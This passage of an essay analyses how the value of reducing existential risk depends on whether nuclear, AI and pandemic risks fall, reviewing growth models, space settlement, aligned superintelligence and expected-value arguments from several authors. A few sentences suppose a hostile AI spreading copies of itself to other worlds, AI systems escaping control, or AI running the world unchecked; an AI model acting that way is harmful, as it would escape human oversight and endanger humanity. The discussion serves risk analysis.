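Measuring risk reduction in percentage points changes the result for a short era. If the danger lasts one century, a one-point cut is worth 100v whether the risk is 2% or 50%, because the same future follows in either case. If the danger lasts longer, a higher risk always lowers the value of a one-point cut.

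### Nuclear projects that depend on AI

The risks from AI and nuclear war may change differently over time. Suppose AI carries a 10% risk this century and none afterwards, while nuclear war carries a 0.1% risk in every century. Only the AI risk fits the time-of-perils pattern. A project that removes this century's nuclear risk is then worth 0.9v, only a tenth less than if AI carried no risk.

The project would be worth ten times as much if the nuclear danger also ended. Suppose safe AI helped states dismantle their arsenals or control them reliably, so total risk fell to 0.01% from the next century onwards. Surviving this century would then be worth 10,000v, and removing this century's nuclear risk would be worth 9v. The value of preventing a nuclear war now therefore depends on whether nuclear risk falls later, whatever the reason.

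Two people discussing the subject online also found that the value of reducing one risk can depend on a large fall in overall risk. One started from an existential risk of 0.1% a year, which gives humanity an expected thousand years. Halving that risk permanently would add only another thousand. But if humanity built safe AI and colonised the galaxy, it might last for billions of years. Preventing a nuclear war that could destroy civilisation makes that outcome more likely, so this person concluded that preventing such a war has overwhelming value. The other accepted the reasoning but pointed out that the overwhelming value came from safe AI, or from some other large fall in risk, and could not come from reducing nuclear risk alone. The first replied that colonising the galaxy might be enough even without safe AI.

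If safe AI ends the danger, a funder has to compare nuclear work with working on AI directly. The comparison depends partly on when AI arrives, because nuclear war can prevent a safe transition only if it comes first. Suppose the nuclear risk of 0.1% per century is spread evenly over time and AI arrives in twenty years, so that about 0.02 percentage points of nuclear risk fall before the transition. If AI carries a 10% risk when it arrives and total risk is 0.01% per century from then on, removing that nuclear risk is worth about 1.8v. If AI takes eighty years to arrive, removing the nuclear risk before the transition means four times as many years of protection and is worth about 7.2v. A one-point cut in the AI risk is worth about 100v in both cases. The better use of the funder's money therefore depends on how much less it costs to remove the nuclear risk than to cut the AI risk by one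 point.

### The cap on the value of AI safety

Within a single century, a nuclear risk of 0.1% reduces the value of AI safety work by only a thousandth. Over many centuries it matters far more, because it determines how long humanity can expect to last after surviving the AI transition. Cutting a one-off AI risk by one percentage point raises the chance of survival by almost one point, and survival is worth v/n if nuclear war is the only remaining hazard.

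| Nuclear risk in every century | Value of a one-point cut in a one-off AI risk |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1v |
| 0.5% | 2v |
| 0.1% | 10v |
| 0.01% | 100v |
| 0.001% | 1,000v |

An AI safety funder who moves from the low estimate of nuclear risk (0.1%) to the high one (1%) should therefore divide the long-term value of the work by ten. If AI risk were instead 10% in every century, the same change would hardly matter, because AI risk would keep the expected future short. So people who think of AI as a one-time risk have more reason to care about the nuclear risk that comes after it.

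Nuclear war is only one of the hazards that would remain after a safe AI transition. The value of surviving this century is v divided by the sum of all the remaining risks, so the largest risk affects it most. Suppose, for illustration, that Ord's estimates for engineered pandemics (1 in 30), nuclear war (1 in 1,000) and natural causes (1 in 10,000) held in every century after the transition.

| Risks that remain in every later century | Total | Value of surviving this century |
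|---|---|---|
| Pandemics 3.3%, nuclear war 0.1%, natural causes 0.01% | 3.4% | 29v |
| Pandemics 3.3%, natural causes 0.01% | 3.3% | 30v |
| Pandemics 0.01%, nuclear war 0.1%, natural causes 0.01% | 0.12% | 830v |
| Pandemics 0.01%, nuclear war 0.01%, natural causes 0.01% | 0.03% | 3,300v |
| Natural causes 0.01% | 0.01% | 10,000v |

Permanently ending nuclear risk adds only one century while the pandemic risk stays at 3.3%. Once the pandemic risk is down to 0.01%, reducing nuclear risk to the same level adds about 2,500 centuries. The last row also shows that a residual risk of 0.01% is a strict assumption, because natural causes alone account for all of it.

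The cap comes from assuming that residual risk eventually stops falling. If total risk were 20% this century and halved every century after that, humanity would have about a 65% chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe, and only physical limits would cap the value of the future. But total risk can keep halving only if the risk from every hazard keeps shrinking. If nuclear risk stayed at 0.1% per century, humanity could again expect to last no more than about a thousand centuries, even if every other risk vanished.

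## Are there good reasons to expect risk to fall and stay low?

Sagan thought a civilisation could outlive its time of perils by becoming wise enough to control its inventions or by spreading beyond its home planet. The philosopher Derek Parfit, in *On What Matters* (2011), called the present the hinge of history and thought that humanity would survive its most dangerous period if people acted wisely over the next few centuries. In *The Precipice*, Ord gave humanity about an even chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe and put this century's risk at 1 in 6, which leaves a risk of about 40% for all later centuries together. At a constant 1 in 6 per century, the cumulative risk would reach that level in about three centuries.

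Few people have argued in detail for the time of perils hypothesis. In slides for *Existential Risk and Growth*, the economists Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner (2025) remarked that it had received "surprisingly little" defence given its importance. Thorstad called it "probably false" in 2022, but later, in *High risk, low reward*, he concluded only that nobody had supported it well, which is a weaker claim and easier to defend.

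### Growth: richer societies may buy more safety

As people get richer, an extra dollar of consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose by dying, so they should be willing to give up more for safety. Some economists think pollution rises while a country industrialises and falls once its people can afford to clean up, a hump-shaped pattern known as the environmental Kuznets curve. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, argue that existential risk could follow a similar curve.

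In their model, the level of technology, A, sets the most that society could consume, and it grows at a steady rate. Society consumes a share x of that maximum and gives up the rest for safety, for example by banning a dangerous process or paying for pandemic detection. The annual risk of catastrophe is

δ = k × A^α × x^β

where k is a constant, α measures how strongly technology raises risk, and β measures how strongly sacrifice lowers it. Their simulation uses α = 1 and β = 2. If technology doubles and people go on consuming the same share, risk doubles. If people instead keep their consumption at its old level, x halves, which divides risk by four, so overall risk falls by half. Safety can outpace technology in this way only if β is larger than α. Otherwise society could not bring risk down without cutting its consumption towards zero.

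A planner chooses x to maximise people's welfare over time. While society is poor, the planner sacrifices no consumption for safety, and risk rises with technology. Once consumption is high enough, giving up some of it for safety improves welfare, so the planner starts to lower x and risk falls too. This doesn't require the planner to care much about the distant future, which the simulation discounts at 2% a year.

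Falling risk does not guarantee a chance of lasting survival. The probability of surviving for ever is

e^(−X)

where X is the sum of the annual risks over all future years. If X is infinite, catastrophe is certain. Risk that halves every time the elapsed time doubles still adds up to infinity, so it has to fall faster than that.

Whether risk falls and stays low depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. At γ = 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of welfare. Above 1, each doubling adds less than the one before, and welfare approaches a ceiling. At γ = 1.5, someone who consumes four times the level at which life is just worth living has half the maximum possible welfare, and someone who consumes sixteen times that level has three-quarters. People near the ceiling gain little by getting richer and would lose nearly everything in a catastrophe,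 so the planner keeps spending on safety. Trammell and Aschenbrenner prove that, as long as β is larger than α, the planner's policy gives humanity a chance of lasting survival if γ is above 1 and no chance otherwise. They use 1.5 as a central estimate from the economic literature.

Their simulation starts from a present risk of about 0.1% a year. Risk rises for roughly another 25 years and then declines, and humanity has about a 65% chance of surviving for ever. Their formulas imply that risk eventually halves only about every 173 years, so it would take about 700 years to reach 1% per century and about 1,800 years to reach 0.01% per century. Humanity still probably survives, because the risk starts at roughly 10% per century and falls for most of that time. If the risk in every year were three times as high, the chance of lasting survival would be 27%.

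Three centuries from now, the simulated society would also be giving up about 97% of its potential consumption for safety. Its people would still consume about fourteen times as much as people do today, because technology would have advanced so far. For comparison, Ord estimated that the world spent about $100 million specifically on reducing existential risk in 2020, roughly a millionth of its output. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think this figure greatly understates the real sacrifice, because it leaves out the consumption people forgo when regulators restrict dangerous products.

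### Does the growth argument survive its critics?

Thorstad considers the growth argument among the best for the hypothesis. His objections are to an earlier version by Aschenbrenner, in which risk rose with consumption. Most people who think existential risk is high worry about AI and engineered pathogens, and Thorstad pointed out that these dangers come from new technology much more than from consumption. This objection doesn't apply to the newer model, in which risk rises directly with technology.

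He also doubted that spending on safety reliably reduces risk. For example, technology for deflecting asteroids could protect the Earth, but it would also let someone steer an asteroid towards it. The newer model does not settle this, since it assumes that β is larger than α. Aschenbrenner warned in the original draft that humanity might be unable to avert an eventual catastrophe if risk grew quickly with the size of the economy and research soon yielded less and less.

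The model's single risk rate also obscures the need for safety to outpace technology for every hazard. If sacrifice can outpace the danger from nuclear weapons but not from AI, arms control cannot bring total risk below the AI risk.

Thorstad's remaining objection is that real governments do not behave like the planner. Safety from extinction is a global public good, so each country would prefer others to make the sacrifices it requires. If the model had twenty equal countries, each controlling a twentieth of the world's risk and counting only the losses to its own citizens, they would wait about a century longer than the planner before making any sacrifices, and would then make smaller ones. With the simulation's other numbers unchanged, humanity's chance of surviving for ever would fall from 65% to about 2%. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that their results assume good policy, and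 they cite Shulman and Thornley's view that actual policy is far from optimal.

Rivalry could be worse than neglect. A participant in the 2019 forum discussion *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* argued that fear of conquest can drive countries to spend on war and dangerous technology no matter how rich they are. Currie's draft *Existential Risk and Growth in AI Races* (2026) offers a partly reassuring model in which competitors eventually get rich enough to stop racing, though before then they may invest less in safety than a planner would.

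There is some evidence, though it is thin, for the argument that "it is growth that leads to safety", as Aschenbrenner puts it in *The Risks of Stagnation*. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), models in which societies increasingly put safety ahead of growth seem consistent with the data. In the latest version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) also stress that growth brings forward technical solutions to existing dangers. If a risky technology already exists, they argue, stopping all progress would leave humanity exposed to it indefinitely.

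But the growth argument holds only if people stay in charge of the trade-off between consumption and safety. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) models a world run by AI that does not limit existential risk. In that world, faster growth raises the annual risk of extinction. People cannot spend wealth on safety if they no longer control it. The growth argument is therefore a better reason to expect nuclear risk to fall than to expect humanity to survive the arrival of very capable AI.

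### Wisdom and institutions

Sagan thought humanity was in danger because its power had grown faster than its wisdom. Ord develops this idea by treating humanity as a single agent that is still growing up and could acquire virtues such as prudence, patience and unity. Humanity could become more patient even if the average person did not, because institutions can act over longer horizons than individuals. Bostrom suggested more cautiously that an optimist could expect the "sanity level" of humanity to rise this century, as prejudices fade and people get used to thinking about global risks.

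Thorstad objects that none of them explains why these improvements should be large enough. He takes unity as a test. A country with 5% of the world's people, acting only for its own citizens, already has a twentieth of the reason to prevent extinction that a united world would have. Uniting the world would therefore make preventing extinction at most twenty times as important to whoever was deciding, which he considers far too small a change. (He thinks many countries are that large, but only India and China are. For the United States the factor would be about 24.)

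Thorstad is right that unity alone would not produce a very low risk, but he considers each argument separately, and a factor of twenty can be decisive when combined with growth. The planner and the twenty countries in the calculation above differ by exactly this factor, and the chance of lasting survival is 65% under the planner and 2% under the twenty countries. Unity would make risk about eleven times lower in the long run and start its decline about a century earlier.

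His other test is patience. Some governments have appointed commissioners to speak for future generations, and citizens' assemblies could do the same. Thorstad doubts that voters would accept a government much more patient than they are. Their impatience may not matter much if growth helps to lower risk. The planner in the simulation gives welfare a century from now only about 14% of the weight of welfare today, and still drives risk towards zero.

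The hazards differ in how well people can learn from experience. Engineers made flying safer by investigating crashes, and governments have studied nuclear crises for decades while the weapons changed fairly slowly. They installed hotlines and negotiated inspections after discovering how easily a war could start. No one could investigate an existential catastrophe afterward, so for AI the lessons would have to come from smaller accidents, and a system may be obsolete by the time anyone understands what went wrong with it.

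Even for nuclear war, institutions would have to keep working for a very long time. Dismantling every warhead would not erase the knowledge of how to build one, and a single breakdown in relations could restart an arms race. To lower the risk that nuclear war ends humanity from Ord's estimate of 0.1% per century to 0.01%, governments would have to cut it tenfold and keep it there through hundreds of changes of leadership. Wiser institutions could plausibly achieve the reduction, but there is much less reason to be confident that they could sustain it.

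### Space settlement

Sagan wrote that "every surviving civilization is obliged to become spacefaring," and the astronomer Milan Ćirković has argued that settling space is humanity's only realistic hope of long-term survival. A catastrophe on one planet would leave people alive on the others, who could eventually resettle it.

Settling several self-sufficient worlds could greatly reduce the risk of extinction. If two such worlds each have an independent 0.5% chance per century of destroying themselves in a nuclear war, then by the product rule the chance that both do so in the same century is 0.5% × 0.5%, or one in 40,000. With a third world, the chance that all three do so falls to one in eight million. These figures hold only if the risks are independent. A settlement on Mars that needed spare parts from Earth would die with Earth, and a war between the two planets could destroy both.

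Nuclear war suits this argument because missiles aimed at cities on Earth would not reach Mars, and neither would a nuclear winter. A hostile AI might reach Mars by sending copies of itself by radio, if the settlers had computers it could break into. Suppose AI has a 5% chance per century of destroying humanity on Earth and, if it does, a 90% chance of following the survivors to every other world. The risk of extinction could then not fall below 4.5% per century, however many worlds people settled.

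Engineered pandemics come somewhere in between. The journey to Mars takes months, so most outbreaks would become apparent before a ship arrived, and settlers living in sealed buildings could enforce a quarantine. Settlement would give less protection against a pathogen that someone designed to spread undetected and sent to every world.

Thorstad concludes that space settlement would lower risks that make up little of the total. On Ord's estimates, removing every risk from nuclear war, climate change and natural causes would lower this century's total risk only from about 16.7% to 16.5%. The calculation is a weaker objection to settlement as a way to end nuclear risk, and ending nuclear risk matters a great deal if something else has already dealt with the risk from AI.

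Distance might eventually protect people from AI as well. Ćirković points out that if nothing can travel faster than light, people in other star systems could have years to prepare for a threat. Thorstad replies that humanity won't settle many star systems for millennia, which is too late to make the dangerous era short. Expansion into space could also increase risk. The political scientist Daniel Deudney has argued that it would make military conflict more dangerous, and people who could move asteroids for mining could also use them as weapons.

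### Aligned superintelligence

The remaining argument, which Thorstad set aside, is that AI could end all the other risks. A superintelligence is an AI system far more capable than people at almost everything, and an aligned one would reliably pursue the aims people intend it to have. Bostrom discussed how one such system might govern civilisation.

The arrival of the first superintelligence would make AI risk a one-off risk. If that system was hostile, it would have no equal to stop it. If it was aligned, any later hostile system would face an opponent with more resources and a head start. An aligned superintelligence could also end nuclear risk by finding hidden warheads, verifying that states had disarmed, or making missile attacks useless. It could watch for new pathogens and develop vaccines within days. Unlike the other proposed reasons for risk to fall, it could reduce every large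 risk, and could do so within decades.

The argument requires at least three things to go right.

AI is a one-off risk only if alignment lasts and operating an aligned system is almost perfectly safe. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) separates the risk of advancing to a stronger model, which comes with each advance, from the risk of keeping a model in use, which accumulates every month. Slowing development spreads the first risk over more time but adds to the second.

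Gan examines a proposal by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, to cap the existential risk from each leading AI company at, for example, 1% a month. The group intends the cap for a short period of rapid progress and expects the risk to be much higher without it. But if a risk of 1% a month continued for a century, humanity would have less than one chance in 100,000 of surviving. To reach 0.01% per century, the monthly risk would have to be about 120,000 times lower, or halved about seventeen times.

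In Gan's main scenario, a company that put all its computing power into safety research could halve the risk every 2.9 months, so seventeen halvings would take about four years. That would be very fast for such a large gain in safety, and it assumes that research stays as productive as it was at the start and that its lessons still apply to much stronger models. Gan stresses that nobody has measured how productive safety research is, and the scenario relies on the AI Futures Project's judgements. If each halving took ten times as long, the same improvement would take about forty years.

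Making an AI faithfully obey one government does not change that government's enemies. If several nuclear powers each had an aligned superintelligence, AI itself might no longer threaten humanity, but the states could still fight a nuclear war. Ending nuclear risk requires either one system that can restrain every state or an agreement that all of them accept.

The first would be hard to achieve peacefully. Gan cites an estimate by the AI Futures Project that the leading country is only four to eight months ahead of the next one, which leaves little time to make every other arsenal harmless. An agreement seems more promising, since AI could help with verification, which has often been an obstacle to arms control. But governments would still have to give up weapons that they believe keep them safe. Currie's model suggests that trust between competitors and a large lead would both help, because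 a team that is far enough ahead can be careful and still win.

**Protection has to keep up with new dangers.** A superintelligence would make inventions arrive much faster, including any that could destroy civilization, which Bostrom compares to black balls drawn from an urn. If most new weapons have a cheap defence, a well-meaning AI could find it first, but if some have no such defence, the AI would have to stop anyone from building them, everywhere and permanently.

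Perhaps the most serious objection is that a system that could prevent every forbidden experiment could also prevent every protest. The newsletter article *AI acceleration* cites Ord's "world in chains", in which a global totalitarian regime uses surveillance and indoctrination to make resistance impossible. With no internal or external enemies, the regime could last forever. Ord classes this as an existential catastrophe, but in a model that includes only extinction, it would count as a complete success. Lower extinction risk alone therefore does not show that a future with an all-powerful guardian is worth as much as the valuation assumes.

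The argument from aligned AI is still the best reason to expect a short dangerous era, because the other proposed ways of reducing risk would either take too long or do too little about AI. The argument assumes that humanity survives the creation of superintelligence, so it gives no reason to expect that the era will end well. The time of perils hypothesis requires the same assumption, because it concerns the risk that remains if humanity survives the era. The argument is weakest on whether success with AI would also bring lasting peace between states.

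### What each argument could achieve

The astronomical valuation holds only if every large hazard becomes very small, so a single remaining hazard can undo the gains from removing several others. Suppose aligned AI removed the risks from AI and pandemics but left nuclear rivalry in place, at a risk of 0.5% per century. Humanity could then expect to last only about 200 centuries. If people also settled a second self-sufficient world, with an equal and independent risk of nuclear war, the risk to humanity would fall to 0.0025% per century and its expected future would grow to about 40,000 centuries. Space settlement would achieve little without aligned AI, which in this example has already removed the hazards that could follow people to another planet.

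The table uses the middle estimates of 5% for AI and 0.5% for nuclear war. The figures are illustrative and come from the calculations above. Nobody has a reliable forecast of any of them.

| Argument | Nuclear war | AI | Engineered pandemics | Total risk that could remain, per century |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth | Falls if safety outpaces new weapons | Falls only if people stay in control | Falls if defences outpace new pathogens | 1% after about 700 years, 0.01% after about 1,800 |
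| Wisdom and institutions | Falls, but states could rearm | Falls less, because systems change too fast to learn from | Falls if countries cooperate on detection | About a tenth of what divided countries would leave, if growth continues |
| Space settlement | Falls from 0.5% to 0.0025% with two independent worlds | Falls from 5% to 4.5% if AI can usually follow | Falls for natural spread, less for deliberate attacks | At least 4.5% |
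| Aligned superintelligence | Near zero if it restrains every state, otherwise perhaps unchanged | Near zero if alignment lasts and no rival escapes control | Near zero if defence keeps up | Below 0.01% if everything works, about 0.5% if nuclear rivalry continues |

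## Can risk reduction be worth a great deal without confidence that risk will fall?

Someone who finds all of those arguments weak might still value reducing existential risk highly. They might think that even a small chance of a long, safe future justifies the effort, or that protecting people alive today is reason enough to act, whatever happens to risk later.

### Averaging over possible futures

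Suppose a person is 99% sure that risk will stay at 20% per century for ever. They give the remaining 1% to a future in which risk drops to one in a million per century after this one and stays there. If risk stays at 20%, an absolute cut d in this century's risk is worth 5dv. If it drops, the same cut is worth 1,000,000dv, because humanity could then expect to last about a million centuries. The expected value is

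(0.99 × 5dv) + (0.01 × 1,000,000dv) ≈ 10,005dv

A one-point cut is therefore worth about 100v instead of 0.05v, and nearly all of that value comes from the case the person thinks is only 1% likely.

Averaging the later risks before valuing the cut would understate its value. The average later risk is 19.8% per century, and a constant risk of 19.8% would make the cut worth only 5.05dv. The person can use the mean for uncertainty about this century's AI risk. But the value of a long future is proportional to 1/r, which rises steeply as the later risk r approaches zero, so the person has to value the cut in each case and then average the values.

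| Chance that risk falls after this century | Falls to 1% | Falls to 0.01% | Falls to one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14.5dv | 1,005dv | 100,005dv |
| 1% | 6.0dv | 105dv | 10,005dv |
| 0.1% | 5.1dv | 15dv | 1,005dv |
| 0.001% | 5.0dv | 5.1dv | 15dv |

The risk in the last column is a hundredth of Ord's estimate for natural causes alone, so reaching it would also require people to protect themselves from asteroids and supervolcanoes. A delay in reaching low risk matters less. If the dangerous era lasted five centuries instead of one, the 10,005dv would fall to about 4,100dv.

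Chappell (2025), in *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out*, turns this into a general rule. A model that implies low stakes can be 99% likely to be right and still have little effect on the expected value, if the other 1% goes to a model with extremely high stakes. Thorstad had called the arguments for the time of perils hypothesis inconclusive, and Chappell replies that the hypothesis doesn't have to be proven, or even probable. A critic would have to show that a long, safe future is vanishingly unlikely. He allows one exception, since an equally credible chance of an equally large loss could cancel the gain. A stable tyranny that lasted a million centuries might be such a loss, so the 1% has to refer to futures that are good as well as safe.

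One commenter on Chappell's essay objected that anyone who gives 10% to a very long future must also think extinction in some distant century almost impossible, which sounds just as overconfident. The commenter later withdrew the objection after realising that risk could fall quite slowly, in proportion to 1/N in the Nth century, and still leave an enormous expected future. This is true of some such paths. If risk is 20% this century, 10% in the second, 6.7% in the third and so on, humanity can expect to last about 430,000 of the ten million centuries for which Earth may stay habitable. If risk instead goes from one in five to one in six, one in seven and so on, it also eventually falls in proportion to 1/N, but humanity can expect to last only 58 centuries.

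### Tarsney's threshold

How low risk must be also depends on what else the money could do. The philosopher Christian Tarsney, in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, compares two ways of spending $1 million. Public health programmes in poor countries would buy about 10,000 years of healthy life. Work on existential risk, such as pandemic research, would slightly raise humanity's chance of surviving the next thousand years. Tarsney deliberately makes this gain tiny, at two in a hundred trillion. He gets this figure by assuming that if everyone on Earth worked on nothing else for a thousand years, they would raise the chance by one percentage point, and that $1 million buys a proportional share of that effort.

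After the first thousand years, a constant annual rate r determines how long the benefit lasts. This rate includes later extinctions and the chance that another intelligent species would have taken humanity's place anyway. If people begin to settle other stars in a thousand years, at a tenth of the speed of light, the research beats public health when r is below about 0.0135% a year, or 1.3% per century. If people never leave the solar system, r has to be below about 1.2 in 100 million a year, or roughly one in a million per century. Settlement makes this difference because the number of stars within reach grows with the cube of time. Over part of the range, a tenfold fall in r raises the value of the research ten-thousandfold.

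The second threshold is strict partly because Tarsney chose pessimistic inputs. If $1 million bought a one-in-ten-billion gain in survival, and the solar system came to hold a hundred times as much value as today, the research would be the better choice at any rate below 0.6% a year, or 45% per century. Even someone who expected a risk of 20% per century forever could then prefer the research, although at that rate a cut in this century's risk loses 87% of its effect by the end of the thousand years.

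Tarsney does not assume a time of perils. Today's most worrying dangers were mostly unimaginable a century ago, so he thinks new ones could replace them. But his model starts a thousand years from now, and he accepts that any dangerous era may have largely ended by then. Someone who puts today's risk at 10% per century and the later rate below 1.3% already expects a considerable fall.

Tarsney then allows for uncertainty by setting minimum credences. He thinks everyone should give at least a 1-in-1,000 chance to interstellar settlement and, if that happens, at least a 1-in-1,000 chance to a rate of one in a million a year or lower. The resulting one-in-a-million chance of both is enough to make the research worth at least 47 times as much as public health. The ratio rises to at least 160 billion if he adds a 1-in-100 chance of travel at 80% of the speed of light and a one-in-a-million chance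 of vast populations of digital minds that run on the energy of whole stars. A referee suggested that the probabilities of such speeds and populations might be as low as 10^−1000. Tarsney considers this overconfident but admits that the choice is partly subjective.

He also points out that an unknown constant rate behaves like a falling one, because survival is evidence that the rate is low. In the example with 99% and 1%, if humanity survived twenty centuries, people then should raise their probability of being in the safe future from 1% to 41%, and expect a risk of about 12% in the next century. After thirty centuries, the probability would be 87% and the expected risk 2.7%.

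### The hazards have to become safe together

The small chance of a safe future has to be a chance that every large hazard becomes small at once. Suppose AI and nuclear war each have a 10% chance of becoming almost harmless after this century, with a risk of one in two million per century. Otherwise their risks per century stay at their middle values, 5% for AI and 0.5% for nuclear war.

| How the two falls in risk are related | Chance that both happen | Value of a cut d in this century's risk |
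|---|---|---|
| They never happen together | 0% | 37dv |
| They are independent | 1% | 10,000dv |
| They always happen together | 10% | 100,000dv |

Two people who agree about the separate risks from AI and nuclear war could still disagree by a factor of thousands about the value of survival if they disagree about whether those risks would fall together. Aligned superintelligence could lower both, unless rivalry between states kept the nuclear risk high.

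The more hazards a model includes, the more the assumption of independence lowers the estimated value of reducing risk. If five independent hazards each had a 10% chance of becoming safe, the chance of all five becoming safe would be 1 in 100,000. Even if total risk then fell to one in a million per century, that possibility would add only 10dv.

### How much weight can a small credence bear?

Thorstad (2025), in *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)*, objects that his critics choose these probabilities without offering new evidence for them. The claim they need is that risk is perhaps 10% to 20% this century, will fall by a factor of 10,000 or 100,000 within a few centuries, and will then stay low without exception for a million or a billion years. He doesn't think this combination obviously deserves a probability near 1%, or even near one in a quadrillion. Detailed claims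 about the distant future mostly exclude one another, so most of them must be very improbable. For example, he would readily give a probability below 10^−100 to a future in which everyone has to listen to Christmas carols without end.

Chappell replied in a comment below the post that the carols are far less credible than the time of perils, and that his 1% was only meant to illustrate how expected value works. He is right about the logic. If the later risk is one in a million, the safe future adds less than the dangerous one only when the probability of the safe future is below about 1 in 200,000. If the later risk is 0.01%, the threshold is about 1 in 2,000. The arguments from growth and aligned AI are too weak to make anyone confident that risk will fall, but being 99.9995% sure that it won't would also take a very good argument.

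Thorstad's point about repetition is harder to answer. Defenders of large valuations often answer doubts about later risk, future population and moral theory in the same way, and each answer multiplies the value by another small number. Bentham's Bulldog starts with a number large enough to withstand several such reductions. He gives a 0.01% chance to Bostrom's figure of 10^52 future people, which still leaves 10^48 in expectation. The 10,005dv in the worked example can withstand far fewer. If the safe future also depended on two further conditions, each with a 1% chance of holding, it would contribute only 1dv, less than the 5dv from constant risk.

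Some people would refuse the bet even if they agreed on the probabilities. Philosophers call it fanaticism to let tiny chances of enormous value decide what to do. One way to avoid it is to ignore every probability below some threshold. Thorstad mentions proposed thresholds of about 1 in 100,000 from the Marquis de Condorcet, 1 in a million from Borel and 1 in 2 quadrillion from Bradley Monton.

Large programmes do better under such rules than small grants. If a government lowers risk by one percentage point and there is a 1% chance that a safe future will follow, it has a 1-in-10,000 chance of making that future happen, above all three thresholds. A grant that lowers risk by one in a billion has a 1-in-100-billion chance, above only Monton's. Tarsney warns that most of the advantage of existential-risk work over public health could depend on a combined probability of 10^−18 or less, though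 with more optimistic inputs that probability might be 10^−8 or more. He thinks the case may hold only for people willing to accept such bets.

Greaves and MacAskill, whom Thorstad quotes, reply that society as a whole has much better odds. They estimate that $1 billion of well-targeted spending would have at least a 1-in-100,000 chance of preventing an existential catastrophe from AI. For comparison, people wear seat belts on a 500-mile drive to guard against a risk of about 1 in a million. But if preventing the catastrophe has only a 1% chance of leading to a safe future, the chance that the spending leads to one falls from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10 million, which is below Borel's threshold. The spending would still have a 1-in-100,000 chance of saving the people alive at the time.

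### Counting only people alive today

Shulman and Thornley justify government spending by its benefits to people alive today. They propose that the United States fund a decade of vaccine development, pathogen monitoring, nuclear arms control and AI safety research. The costs they list total about $320 billion, nearly $300 billion of it for pandemics, and they allow for up to $400 billion. They expect this spending to lower the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least five billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points over the decade.

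Such a cut would save about 181,500 American lives in expectation. US agencies assign a dollar value to each life saved when they assess safety rules. At $7 million per life, the lowest figure the Department of Transportation uses, these lives are worth $1.27 trillion, or $646 billion after discounting at 7% a year for ten years. About $517 billion of that goes to Americans who are already alive, so the programme passes the test even if only they count. Shulman and Thornley think 0.5 points is a better estimate of the cut, which would make the benefits more than five times the costs. If the value per life is also higher and the discount rate lower, the ratio exceeds 20.

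The 0.1-point figure is the weakest part of the calculation. Shulman and Thornley defend it by asking readers to imagine many versions of the world that fit current evidence, and to agree that the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. This is a plausible judgement, but still a judgement. When only living Americans are counted, the programme would fail the test if the true figure were below about 0.08 points.

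They prefer this argument to the one from future generations because the latter would require governments to impose extreme costs on living people for tiny reductions in risk, which voters would not accept. They think policies based on ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk by almost as much.

A philanthropist might reach a different conclusion from a government. Cutting the risk by 0.1 percentage points would save about five million lives worldwide in expectation, at $80,000 each. If the cut were 0.5 points, the cost would fall to $16,000 each. Both figures are low by the standards of American safety rules, but Tarsney cites a GiveWell estimate of about $3,000 per life for vitamin A supplements. A donor who cares only about people alive today would therefore need to find the cheapest parts of the programme or give to public health instead.

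Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, applies the same kind of reasoning to AI alone. At $10 million per life, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's economic output per head. In his model, a one-off AI risk arrives after ten years, and until then people divide their income between consumption and safety. The baseline risk is 1%, and spending could remove at most half of it. Spending an entire year's output would remove half of that removable part. The best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP on safety every year for the decade, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. If people also care about one future generation the size of the present one, the best share rises to 29.5%.

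Jones then ran ten million simulations that varied the size of the risk, how effective the spending is and other inputs. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65% of the simulations and zero in 33%. Even 1% of US GDP is more than $310 billion a year, and Jones told Gilson (2026) that the right amount is "way bigger than anything we're spending now".

In this model, spending is zero when the risk is small or the money has little effect. With the other baseline inputs unchanged, no spending is worthwhile unless the risk over the decade exceeds about 0.24%. The superforecasters' median of 0.38% by 2100 is equivalent to about 0.05% a decade, so someone who accepted it would spend nothing.

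Governments have not valued protection from extinction this highly in the past. In *Existential AI risk*, Chevalier (2025) estimates from spending on asteroid defence that the United States has acted as if an American life were worth about $0.75 million, a tenth of the benchmark she takes from Jones. Voters may not think of extinction as the sum of individual deaths, or may find very small probabilities hard to judge, and each country may hope that others will pay. Chevalier adds that if the United States restrained its AI development, other countries might respond by taking more risks. Her comparison casts more doubt on whether governments will spend what Jones recommends than on whether they should.

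### AI risk over one lifetime

Jones notes that other hazards would work like a higher discount rate and would hardly affect these results if they were small. Even a 10% chance that something else killed everyone during the same decade would lower his baseline spending only from 15.8% to about 14.7% of GDP.

The same is true of nuclear projects. Preventing a war gives a person alive today at most the rest of their life, so AI risk matters only to the extent that it threatens those years. The next table shows the share of a nuclear project's value that remains after allowing for AI risk. The lifetime column assumes that the person has forty years left to live and that the AI risk is spread evenly over time. The last column counts every future century, and assumes that AI risk recurs and that nuclear risk is 0.1% per century.

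| AI risk per century | One lifetime | One century, 1 − a | All future centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99.8% | 99% | 9% |
| 10% | 98% | 90% | 1% |
| 25% | 94% | 75% | 0.4% |
| 50% | 87% | 50% | 0.2% |

The lifetime shares are higher than 1 − a because people face less AI risk over forty years than over a hundred, and because a person whom AI kills in twenty years has still gained twenty years of life. If all the AI risk came next year, the lifetime share would fall to about 1 − a. A nuclear funder who cares about living people can therefore accept a high estimate of AI risk, even if that risk recurs every century, and still have most of the original reason for reducing nuclear risk.

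Counting living people also narrows the gap between the two causes, because it includes nuclear wars that humanity would survive. Suppose a full-scale war killed five billion people and an AI catastrophe killed everyone. On Ord's estimates of 5% per century for the war and 10% for the AI catastrophe, halving AI risk would save about three times as many people as halving nuclear risk.

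## What changes if the risks affect each other or strike in a particular order?

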